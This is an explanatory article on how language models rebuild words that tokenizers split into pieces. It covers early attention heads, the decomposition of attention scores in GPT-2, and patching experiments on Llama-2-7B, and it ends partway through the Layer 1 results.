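# Previous-token attention and detokenization in language models

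## Why a model has to rebuild words from tokens

Detokenization is the process by which a language model combines the tokens of a word or phrase into one internal representation. Before a model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer usually gives common words their own token but splits rarer words and many names into several. Most of the rebuilding happens in the model's early layers and depends on attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) named the process in *Softmax Linear Units*, where they described early-layer neurons that respond to the last token of a word such as "Trend|ing".

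### How tokenizers cut words

A model with a vocabulary of whole words has no entry for a word outside that vocabulary. Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s typically stopped at 30,000 to 50,000 words. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, addressed this limit by adapting byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm, to split words into smaller units. The algorithm starts with single characters and a mark for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighboring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for as many merges as the designer chooses. Given a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it joins "r" to the end mark, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the final "r". It can then split "lower", which isn't in the dictionary, into "low" and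 "er".

Those two pieces happen to carry meaning, and Sennrich and colleagues were counting on such cases. They judged that a translator could work out most of 100 rare words from their German training text part by part; 56 were compounds. But the merges depend only on frequency, so the pieces often don't match the meaningful parts of a word. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model used in many of the detokenization experiments, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Its tokenizer splits "northeastern" into [_n, ort, he, astern], where the underscore stands for a preceding space. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that none of the four pieces corresponds to "north" or "east". Capitalization also changes the split. "Hawaii" becomes [_Hawai, i], while "hawaii" becomes [_ha, w, ai, i].

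Even a missing space can split a word into several tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark. Some pieces are also misleading, as when "patrolling" becomes "pat" and "rolling", two English words unrelated to patrols.

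The same word can reach the model as quite different token sequences. Its predictions should be much the same each time, but they aren't always. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as one token, and the model rebuilt "advanced" from one split but not from another. When the word was split into "ad" and "vanced", the next-token predictions stayed close to those for the intact word, with continuations such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", which looks far more sensible to an English speaker, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word (draft, diet).

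### The parts of the model

The models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, its embedding, and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding and to which every layer adds its output. Information that one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some layer removes it. In Llama-2-7B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and passes through 32 blocks. A final matrix, the unembedding, then converts it into a score for every possible next token.

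An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, where the $W$ matrices are fixed after training. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at an earlier position $j$ sets a weight $A_{ij}$, and the weights for each $i$ sum to one. The head then adds

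$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. Queries and keys thus decide where the head looks, and values decide what it copies from there. A previous-token head is one whose weight falls mainly on position $i-1$. On "northeastern", such a head at "astern" would copy something about "he". Heads with this sort of fixed positional preference turn up in very small models: in a transformer with a single attention layer, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found one that attends to either the current token or the one before it.

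*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the MLP layer, which some papers call the feedforward network (FFN), as a two-layer network that processes each token position independently. The first matrix expands the residual stream into a list of numbers that is typically four times as long. A nonlinear function acts on these numbers, and a second matrix maps the result back into the stream. The entries of the longer list are the layer's neurons.

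This division of labor suggests why a model would need both kinds of layer to rebuild a word. An MLP layer at "astern" cannot use "he" until a head has brought it there. A head is poorly suited to recognizing a particular combination of tokens, because it adds up contributions from separate positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe the resulting errors in a model with only one attention layer and no MLP. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Multi-token words pose the same kind of problem, since "rolling" means one thing after "pat" and another after "st". A neuron is nonlinear, so it can respond to the pair without responding to either token alone.

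This report numbers layers from zero, so the first block is Layer 0 and the last block of Llama-2-7B is Layer 31. The residual stream at the input of Layer 0 holds only the token's embedding (Feucht and colleagues label that point −1). At the output of Layer 0, it also includes what that block added. Where a paper counts differently, this report converts its layer numbers or notes the difference.

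### Why the whole word appears at its last token

In most language models, a mask on the attention weights keeps each position from drawing on later ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) states that only the final position of a prompt therefore has access to the entire input. The same holds for a single word. The residual stream at "_n" cannot contain anything copied from "ort", "he" or "astern", however many layers it passes through. All four pieces are first available at the position of "astern", so researchers look for the finished word there.

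Names work the same way. Feucht and colleagues give the example of the Space Needle in Seattle. A model cannot attach facts about Seattle to "Space" before "Needle" arrives, because the text could also continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station". They add that this is not a strict rule, since a model may already represent the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff". How early that happens depends on how common the name is and on cues in the surrounding text. In such cases, the earlier position holds a prediction of the name, which later tokens may contradict.

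### The claim in three steps

The hypothesis is that attention heads in early layers bring information about a word's earlier tokens to the position of its last token, where MLP layers combine it with the last token to represent the whole word. Later layers would then use this representation much as if the tokenizer had supplied the word as a single token.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, illustrate the gathering and combining steps with "unhappiness", which a tokenizer may split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention moves information from "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness", where the MLP layers retrieve the full word from what the paper calls an inner lexicon, a store of words beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. Busigin and Pinter find the same division of work between attention and MLP layers but doubt that the MLP layer retrieves a stored entry.

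Each step can be read as a weak or a strong claim. For the gathering step, the weak claim is that information about "un" is present at "appiness" after the early layers, and the strong claim is that the model's representation of "unhappiness" depends on that information having arrived. A study can establish the weak claim without establishing the strong one, and which it establishes depends largely on the method used.

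### Four instruments

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input. It computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the internal vector. The researcher fits only $W$ and $b$ and doesn't change the model. Feucht and colleagues, for instance, trained probes to predict the token one, two or three places earlier from the vector at a given position.

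The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's own unembedding to vectors from the middle of the network, as if they came from the last layer, and takes the top-scoring tokens, which requires no training. Those tokens are guesses about the next word, so Kaplan and colleagues used the input embeddings instead when they wanted to identify the current word.

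*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to decode its own internal vectors. The researcher takes a vector from one run and inserts it into a different prompt, such as "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", in place of X. If the model then writes "unhappiness", the word was recoverable from that one vector.

In activation patching, the researcher overwrites some of the internal vectors in one run with vectors saved from a run on another input, and observes how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If placing a single vector from the Eiffel Tower run in the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome toward Paris, that vector was sufficient to produce the change in that context.

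Only activation patching tests whether information has an effect. Probes, the logit lens and Patchscopes show that information is present in a form that someone can extract, which is far from showing that the model uses it. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists the correlational nature of probing among the main criticisms of the method. Experiments on synthetic data in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks encode properties incidentally, so high probe accuracy does not show what a network relies on. A vector can also carry what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which remains from earlier processing but is not used afterwards. This can happen in the residual stream because whatever a layer adds stays there by default. If a probe finds "he" at the position of "astern", the model may be using it to represent "northeastern", or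 it may be left over. A probe's failure to find information is also hard to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

The logit lens also becomes substantially less accurate in early layers, according to Ghandeharioun and colleagues, and detokenization mostly takes place in those layers. It can name only items in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so it will never return "northeastern" for Llama-2-7B. Patchscopes can return such words, but the layers that run after the insertion may add information of their own, so a correct answer does not prove that the vector held the entire word. Although Patchscopes involves a kind of patching, it moves the vector out of its original sentence, so a success does not show whether the original run used the vector.

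A successful activation patch shows that a vector can produce a result, but not that the model depends on it. To test dependence, researchers use ablation, removing a component's output, often by setting it to zero, and checking what the model can no longer do. Some detokenization experiments measure whether an internal vector moves toward that of the intact word, while others measure whether the model's next-token prediction or its answer to a question changes. A patch that moves the vector may not change the prediction or the answer.

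## How early attention heads find the earlier pieces of a word

A head at "astern" can copy information from "he" only if it puts its attention weight there rather than on the many other earlier positions. In the first few layers, attention falls mostly on nearby tokens, and some heads also give more weight to tokens that often come just before the current one. When the earlier piece of the word meets both conditions, it gets most of the head's weight.

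### How local the early layers are

If early layers processed only nearby tokens, removing the rest of a prompt would leave their output unchanged. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, while studying how models recall facts about athletes (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., *Fact Finding*, 2023). The team ran passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, through the model and saved the residual stream at a given token. It then cut each passage to the most recent five or ten tokens, ran the model again and compared the two vectors at every layer.

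The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Residual streams share a large common component, so any two of them look alike at first. The team therefore subtracted the mean vector $\mu$ over all tokens before comparing the vector $x$ from the full passage with the vector $x'$ from the cut one:

$$\frac{(x-\mu)\cdot(x'-\mu)}{\lVert x-\mu\rVert\,\lVert x'-\mu\rVert}$$

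The square of the similarity is easier to interpret. If the residual stream held 100 independently varying pieces of information, a similarity of 0.9 would suggest that about 81 of them were the same in both runs.

With five tokens of context, the similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones. It fell gradually from Layer 0 to Layer 10, then stayed roughly level until it rose in the final layer.

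The very first layer already adds a good deal of information from the current token's neighbors. When the team cut the passages down to the current token alone, preceded only by the marker that opens a text, the similarity was far lower than with five tokens, even just after Layer 0. Without this test, the high similarity in early layers could have had a simpler explanation. Each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so the early stream might still have consisted mostly of the current token's embedding, which stays the same however much of the preceding text is cut.

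Early layers also use some distant context, though. Even with ten tokens of context, the similarity usually wasn't close to 1, and it was already falling during the first ten layers, so information from text further back must be entering the residual stream there. The team expected some long-range processing, since even GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, has a head in Layer 0 that attends to earlier copies of the current token.

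The similarity also depended on the type of token. The team sorted tokens into punctuation marks, a hand-made list of common words such as "and" and "the", other tokens made of letters, and everything else. After Layer 0, with ten tokens of context, the similarity was extremely high for the other letter tokens, notably lower for common words and substantially lower for punctuation. The team guesses that many of these letter tokens are word fragments, which the model has to join to their neighbors before it can do much else with them. A comma has a clear meaning without its neighbors, so the model can start long-range processing sooner.

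That explanation fits the detokenization account, but the test doesn't separate it from other explanations. The letter category also includes whole words that aren't on the list of common words. Punctuation has its own peculiarities too. The team mentions that a full stop or newline sometimes serves as a "resting position" with an unusually large vector, and that a comma can carry a summary of a clause longer than ten tokens.

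### A detokenization stage

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that language models process text in four stages: detokenization, building up features of the text, converting those features into predictions, and sharpening the predictions. As part of the evidence, they measured the average attention weight that tokens placed on the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens in each layer of several GPT-2, Phi and Pythia models. Attention was strongly biased toward nearby tokens in early layers, and this bias weakened with depth.

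Other evidence comes from deleting a layer or swapping it with its neighbor. The GPT-2 and Pythia models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original next-token accuracy after such a change, and deleting a middle layer did especially little harm. Deleting the first layer, however, ruined every model's predictions, spreading probability thinly over many tokens.

Lad and colleagues attribute this collapse to later layers' reliance on Layer 0 rather than to the loss of detokenization. They regard Layer 0 as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token, with the joining of nearby tokens starting immediately afterwards. Without Layer 0, the rest of the network receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. On this reading, the deletion experiment provides little evidence about how the model assembles words.

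The claim that the first layer depends only on the current token is also too strong. In Google DeepMind's control on Pythia 2.8B, one of the models that Lad and colleagues tested, five tokens of context gave a much better match than one token just after Layer 0. The claim does hold for the MLP layer in Layer 0. Pythia models run the attention and MLP layers of each block in parallel on the same input, so this MLP layer receives only the current token's embedding. The attention layer can already read earlier positions.

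Lad and colleagues also looked for individual heads that handle multi-token words. They built two sets of 16-token inputs. In one set, the last four tokens formed a single word, such as "shenanigans" or "circumnavigate", and in the other they didn't. In Pythia 2.8B, the head they label layer 2, head 5 attended from the last token of a word most strongly to the word's first token and less to the pieces in between. It showed no such pattern on the other set.

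Lad and colleagues call this a subjoiner head. It differs from a previous-token head, which would put most of its weight on the third of the four pieces. So a model can use different kinds of heads to collect the pieces of a long word, and Lad and colleagues present the subjoiner head as only one of many mechanisms. They also caution that averages over many tokens, like those in their layer-by-layer measurements, may hide effects that occur only for particular kinds of token.

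### When earlier tokens stop mattering

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) tested when the current token's vector has taken in most of the information it needs from earlier positions. Deleting a layer can't show this because it affects every position at once. The study instead replaced the vectors at all earlier positions, at a chosen layer, with noise of the same magnitude, and left the current token's vector alone. The layers before that point had run normally, so if the model still answered correctly, the current token's vector must already have contained most of the necessary information. In a gentler version, the study froze the earlier positions, so that all later layers used their vectors from the chosen layer.

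In tests on the capitals of 194 countries, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, lost no accuracy when the earlier positions were frozen throughout the upper half of the network, or when noise was added in roughly the top 30% of layers. In almost every case, interfering before a critical layer reduced accuracy nearly to chance, while interfering after it did much less damage. The critical layer ranged from layer 8 for freezing in Llama-2-7B to layer 25 for one kind of noise in Yi-6B.

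In a third manipulation, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt. They chose pairs of countries whose names have the same number of tokens. The model answered "Paris" when they made the swap in the lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when they made it in the top third of the network.

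The division is less clear on other tasks. When Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, did single-digit arithmetic, noise was harmless only in the top 10% of layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers always reduced accuracy to chance. On a reading-comprehension test, Mistral-7B matched its normal performance only when the freezing began after 30 of its 32 layers.

These interventions are causal evidence that information from earlier tokens matters most in the lower layers. But the gathering phase lasts for a third to two-thirds of the layers or more, much longer than the first few layers in which words are thought to form. It includes the gathering of all the information used at the final position, such as which country the question is about. Isolating word formation requires comparing words split into several tokens with words that are single tokens.

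### Attention inside split words

Kaplan and colleagues made that comparison in Llama-2-7B. They extracted every word that the tokenizer had split into two tokens from 1,000 Wikipedia documents, which gave them 5,571 words. They fed the words to the model in their original context and measured the average attention weight from the second token to the first at each layer. As a control, they measured the attention weight from single-token words to the token before them, which belongs to a different word.

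For the split words, attention to the first piece was high in the first two or three layers and then dropped by up to about 90%. Single-token words followed a similar curve with a lower early peak, and for most of the later layers their attention to the preceding token was the higher of the two. Words of three and four tokens showed much the same trend. A significance test at each layer gives a more detailed picture:

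| Layers | Which words attend more to the preceding token |
|---|---|
| 0 | Single-token words |
| 1–2 | Split words |
| 3–17 | Single-token words |
| 18–30 | Mixed: split words at 18, 21, 25, 27, 29 and 30, single-token words at the rest |
| 31 | No significant difference |

The extra attention within split words is therefore confined to Layers 1 and 2, apart from scattered reversals late in the network. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model first collects information from the earlier pieces and then largely ignores them. This describes Layers 1 to 17 well. For the later layers, which show no coherent pattern, they suggest that attention in general matters less. With thousands of words in the sample, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the later reversals may be too small to matter.

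Attention weights can't show that the model uses what it attends to. If the value vector at a position is short, even a large weight on it adds little to the residual stream. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) cite an extreme case from GPT-2 Medium, where the value vector of the start-of-text marker is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Suppose a head put 90% of its weight on that marker and 10% on a token with a value vector of average length. The marker would contribute $0.9/19.4 \approx 0.05$ of an average value vector, and the other token would contribute 0.1, about twice as much.

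A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first position, which researchers call an attention sink. Kaplan and colleagues' measurement therefore shows where the heads could be copying from. Showing that the copying matters takes an intervention, such as the activation patching that Busigin and Pinter used to trace detokenization in the same model to Layer 1.

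### Six terms in an attention score

Locality narrows the search to a few tokens, but it doesn't explain why a head at "iens" would favor "_sap" over another nearby token. Kamoda and colleagues studied this question using the weights of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They analyzed only the attention in Layer 0. The input to that layer contains only a token embedding and a position embedding, so they could calculate how a head scores any pair of tokens at any pair of positions without running the model on text.

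GPT-2 gives each position $i$ its own learned vector $p_i$ and adds it to the embedding $e_i$ of the token there. The sum then goes through a normalization step, LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and applies a fixed scaling and shift. Everything except the division can be absorbed into the query and key matrices. The effective input to the attention layer is then

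$$x_i = \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

In GPT-2, queries and keys also have constant vectors, called biases, so $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$. The head divides the scores by a constant, the square root of the length $d'$ of its query and key vectors, and converts them to weights with the softmax function:

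$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d'})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im}/\sqrt{d'})}$$

Multiplying out the dot product gives $q_i \cdot W_K x_j + q_i \cdot b_K$. The second part is the same for every earlier position $j$. Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels, so the key bias $b_K$ has no effect on attention at all. What remains, after substituting for $q_i$, is

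$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_j + c^\top x_j, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K, \quad c = W_K^\top b_Q.$$

The first part compares the current position with an earlier one. The second depends only on the earlier position and acts as a standing preference for or against it. Replacing each $x$ by its token and position components splits the first part into four terms and the second into two:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{c^\top e_j + c^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

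Kamoda and colleagues tested how much each term matters by subtracting the terms one at a time from the scores on real text and measuring how much the attention weights changed. They report results for heads 1 and 7 in particular.

| Term | What it depends on | Role in the first layer of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| $e_i^\top M e_j$ | Current token and earlier token | Large; in some heads it favors tokens that often precede the current one |
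| $p_i^\top M p_j$ | Current position and earlier position | Large; rises and falls in waves, with high values nearby |
| $p_i^\top M e_j$ | Current position and earlier token | Small |
| $e_i^\top M p_j$ | Current token and earlier position | Small |
| $c^\top e_j$ | Earlier token only | Large; in head 7 it favors rarer tokens |
| $c^\top p_j$ | Earlier position only | Large; rises steadily toward the current position |

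### From "iens" to "_sap"

The token-token term, $e_i^\top M e_j$, measures a head's affinity for a pair of tokens regardless of their positions. Kamoda and colleagues computed this term for the current token "iens" paired with each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In both head 4 and head 7, "_sap" scored highest, which completes "_sapiens". In head 7, "Al" came second and "_al" fifth, completing "Aliens" and "_aliens". With "tarian" as the current token, "Liber" scored highest in head 4.

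Other heads have quite different affinities. Head 1 gives the highest scores to pairs of identical tokens, so from "iens" it would favor an earlier "iens". That may help detect repetition, but it doesn't help join "_sap" to "iens".

To compare the heads, Kamoda and colleagues checked the affinities against bigram counts from OpenWebText, a large body of web text. For each current token, they ranked all 50,257 candidates for the previous token by token-token score and tested whether the ones that often precede it came out near the top. They summarized the result as an AUROC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives as the cutoff score changes. It is 1 when the ranking separates the frequent pairs perfectly and 0.5 when it is no better than random.

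Averaged over all current tokens, head 7 had the highest AUROC at 0.88, followed by head 11 at 0.81, head 6 at 0.79 and head 0 at 0.73. Head 1 scored 0.40, and head 5 was lowest at 0.29. Heads in the same layer range from a strong preference for common bigrams to a preference against them. The average can also understate a head's preference for particular bigrams. Head 4 scored only 0.69, although it ranked "_sap" and "Liber" first for their partners.

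A bigram count doesn't distinguish two pieces of a word from two words that often occur together. For the current token "_Jackson", the top three candidates in head 7 were "_Peter", "_Jesse" and "_Michael". A high AUROC therefore identifies heads that join common sequences of tokens, whether or not they form a single word.

### Why nearby tokens win

The affinity between "_sap" and "iens" is almost the same whether "_sap" is one token back or 400, so affinity alone can't keep the head from attending to a "_sap" in a different paragraph. In GPT-2, the two purely positional terms prevent this.

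The simpler term, $c^\top p_j$, grows almost linearly with the position $j$. A token at position 200 can attend only to positions 0 to 200, and the term is largest near 200. The same holds for almost any current position, so the term favors nearby tokens even though it does not depend on the current position. GPT-2 learned this slope in training, whereas ALiBi, a positional encoding that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, has such a slope by design.

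The other term, $p_i^\top M p_j$, compares the two positions. For a token at position 500, it rises and falls in waves across the text but is also high near the current position. After the softmax, the sum of the two terms puts nearly all the weight on the last few tokens, and the waves almost disappear.

Kamoda and colleagues then measured attention weights at position 500 on texts from OpenWebText. The weights in head 7 closely matched the pattern predicted from the two positional terms alone. Kamoda and colleagues attribute the mismatch in head 1 to its strong attention to identical tokens. Its token-token scores range from roughly −50 to 100, while its position-position scores stay between about −40 and 0, so a token match can easily outweigh the effect of distance.

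The term $c^\top e_j$, which depends only on the earlier token, complicates Kaplan and colleagues' comparison. In head 7, this term has a rank correlation of −0.68 with how often the token occurs, so the head tends to attend more to rare tokens wherever they appear. The first piece of a split word is probably rarer, on average, than the token before a single-token word, which is often a common token such as "the" or a comma. If heads in Llama-2-7B also attended more to rare tokens, part of the extra attention in Layers 1 and 2 would go to the first piece because it is rare, not because it belongs to the same word.

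### A worked example

This example uses a head at the last token of "Al studied early sapiens", which GPT-2 would receive as [Al, _studied, _early, _sap, iens]. The scores below are invented for illustration and represent values after division by $\sqrt{d'}$. The affinity column represents the token-token term, and the nearness column combines the two positional terms.

| Token | Affinity | Nearness | Sum | Weight from affinity alone | Weight from nearness alone | Weight from the sum |
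|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| _studied | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| _early | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| _sap | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| iens | −1 | 4 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Both "Al" and "_sap" form words with "iens", so affinity alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Nearness alone puts most of the weight on "iens" itself, because it is the closest position. When the scores combine affinity and nearness, "_sap" receives $e^6/(e^3 + e^1 + e^2 + e^6 + e^3) \approx 0.89$ of the weight.

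Adding scores has such a strong effect because the softmax turns sums into products: $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$. A token needs fairly high scores for both affinity and closeness to stand out. "Al" has the affinity but is too far away, and "iens" is close but has no affinity with itself.

### Heads that merge subwords

Researchers had noticed heads like GPT-2's head 7 earlier. Kaplan and colleagues trace the observation of heads that merge subwords to *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019), which studied machine translation models. These models also received some words in pieces, because their input was split using byte-pair encoding with 32,000 merges. The encoder, which processes the source sentence, had six layers with eight heads each. Unlike the models discussed so far, it could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

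Correia and colleagues wanted heads whose roles would be easier to identify. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every head mixes in a little of every token. They replaced it with a family of functions that can assign exact zeros, and let each head learn its own setting $\alpha$ between 1, which is the ordinary softmax, and 2, which is the sparsest. At $\alpha = 2$, the weight on a token with score $z_j$ is

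$$\max(z_j - \tau,\, 0),$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is whatever number makes the weights sum to one. Applied to the summed scores in the example above, the threshold is 5. "_sap" then gets a weight of exactly 1 and every other token gets 0.

The change did not reduce translation quality. On English to German, the model with learned settings scored 26.93 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 26.02 for the ordinary softmax. In the encoder, the learned settings fell into two groups, one very sparse and one close to the softmax, so some heads learned to focus on a few tokens while others still spread their attention over many.

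Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, again found subword-merging heads in Llama 2, along with previous-token heads. Their method traces a prediction back through the network, keeping only the components and connections that contributed most to it. It estimates these contributions from a single run, a procedure called attribution. Both kinds of head were important for the model's predictions in general, not only for particular types of text.

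Attribution is more informative than attention weights because it estimates what a head contributes to the prediction as well as where it attends. It also works on any text, whereas activation patching usually needs matched pairs of prompts. But attribution does not intervene on the model, so Ferrando and Voita's result makes it likely, but does not prove, that subword merging matters in ordinary text.

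### What turns the mechanism off

The split into six terms depends on features specific to GPT-2. Later models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no query bias, so $c$ is zero and both terms containing it vanish. Many models also encode position without adding a position vector to the embedding. Kamoda and colleagues examined only Layer 0, but in Llama-2-7B the extra attention within split words begins at Layer 1.

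A gap also remains within GPT-2 itself, because the positional terms don't depend on whether the current word has been split. A single-token word doesn't need to be joined to anything, so a head that serves detokenization should attend to the preceding token only when the current word has been split. But if the last token in the worked example were a single-token word with no affinity for any token in the text, the weights would be those in the nearness column, and 23% of the attention would still go to the preceding token.

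The token-token term can't fully make up for this because it tracks how often two tokens occur together, not whether they belong to the same word. For example, head 7 has a strong affinity between "_Jackson" and "_Michael", even though "_Jackson" is a complete word. In Llama-2-7B, the mechanism seems weaker for single-token words but not absent, since their attention to the preceding token also has an early peak.

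The leading space in GPT-2's tokens is a possible cue. It marks "_studied" as the start of a word, and its absence from "iens" suggests a continuation, although punctuation usually has no leading space either. Whether GPT-2's heads rely on this cue is an open question. Kamoda and colleagues leave it to future work to explain how and where the weights implement a switch.

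## What attention passes on and how the MLP layer combines it

To test whether the information that heads copy matters, Busigin and Pinter intervened on Llama-2-7B one component at a time. They took words that the tokenizer normally encodes as a single token, split each into two tokens, and compared what the model computed from the pieces and from the intact word. They drew candidate words from English word lists with 338,850 distinct entries, of which 8,933 are single tokens for Llama-2-7B. The model received each word alone, after the beginning-of-text token.

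### Measuring whether the word came together

The comparison uses two runs, one in which the model receives "table" as a single token and one in which it receives "ta" and "ble". Busigin and Pinter define canonicity as the cosine similarity between the two runs' residual stream vectors at the last token, taken at the output of Layer 30.

Layer 30 is the last layer but one. By then most of the computation has settled, and the final layer has not yet reshaped the vector for next-token prediction. The choice also has empirical support. Among all 32 layers, the similarity at Layer 30 tracked the model's predictions best, with a rank correlation of −0.86 with the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities after the split word and after the whole one. (KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.)

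Busigin and Pinter also tested the link to behavior by ranking the splits by canonicity and dividing them into fifths. In the top fifth, where canonicity averaged 0.97, the model's most likely next token was the same as after the intact word 78% of the time. In the bottom fifth, where canonicity averaged 0.65, it was the same only 24% of the time. The scale is quite compressed, since a canonicity of 0.65 already means that the model has mostly failed to rebuild the word.

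Of the two splits of "advanced" described earlier, "advance|d" failed, while "ad|vanced" gave a KL divergence of only 0.05 from the intact word. Other words behave similarly. The table gives the canonicity of a good and a bad split of each word, with the model's three most likely next tokens.

| Word | After the intact word | After a good split | After a bad split |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | in, on, below | sh + own (0.96): in, on, below | show + n (0.29): ights, roll, eth |
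| median | household, income, sal | med + ian (0.92): et, income, of | media + n (0.26): ation, in, ama |
| gender | comma, and, equality | g + ender (0.98): comma, hyphen, equality | ge + nder (0.36): 8, k, hyphen |
| cried | out, comma, the | c + ried (0.92): out, comma, the | cr + ied (0.29): ie, it, e |

When the model fails, it seems to treat the "n" as the start of a new word. After "show|n" it predicts "ights", as in "nights", and after "media|n" it predicts "ation", as in "nation".

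In all of these examples, the good split leaves the longer piece at the end. The last position starts with the embedding of the last token, and "vanced" or "ender" nearly identifies the word, while "d" or "n" could belong to thousands of words. Busigin and Pinter picked the words in the table from those with the largest difference between their best and worst splits, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere. The examples still suggest that some splits succeed largely because of their last token, which matters for interpreting the MLP results below.

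### Pairs that share one token

Moving the split within a word changes both tokens, so comparing "sh|own" with "show|n" can't isolate the effect of either one. Busigin and Pinter therefore paired different words that share one token. In each pair, one split succeeded and the other failed, and their canonicities differed by at least 0.30.

In 6,409 pairs, the two words share their last token, as in "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48). The last position starts from the same embedding in both runs, so any later difference there must come from the first token through attention.

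In the other 6,254 pairs, the words share their first token, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Because the first position cannot attend to later tokens, its residual stream is identical in the two runs at every layer. A head at the last position therefore reads the same value vector from the first position in both runs, though its attention weights may differ because the query comes from the last token.

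For each pair, Busigin and Pinter saved the output of one component at the last position of the successful run, wrote it into the failed run at the same place, and let the remaining layers finish. They then compared the result with the vector for the successful word. If the output comes from "po|or" and goes into the run on "err|or", for example, they check how far the final vector resembles the one for "poor". The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes,

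$$\frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}},$$

where each $c$ is the cosine similarity to the successful word's single-token vector at Layer 30. A patch with no effect scores 0%, and one that fully rebuilds the successful word scores 100%.

### Layer 1 attention carries the first token

In pairs with the same last token, such as "po|or" and "err|or", one vector was patched from the successful run ("po|or") into the other run ("err|or"). Patching the output of the Layer 1 attention layer raised the average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69. The similarity in the successful run itself was 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap, since $(0.69-0.44)/(0.91-0.44) \approx 0.53$. No other single component in any layer had as large an effect.

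Patching the entire residual stream at the output of Layer 1 closed 60.5% of the gap, only slightly more than patching the attention output alone. Later layers probably account for the rest, because their heads can still read "err" at the first position.

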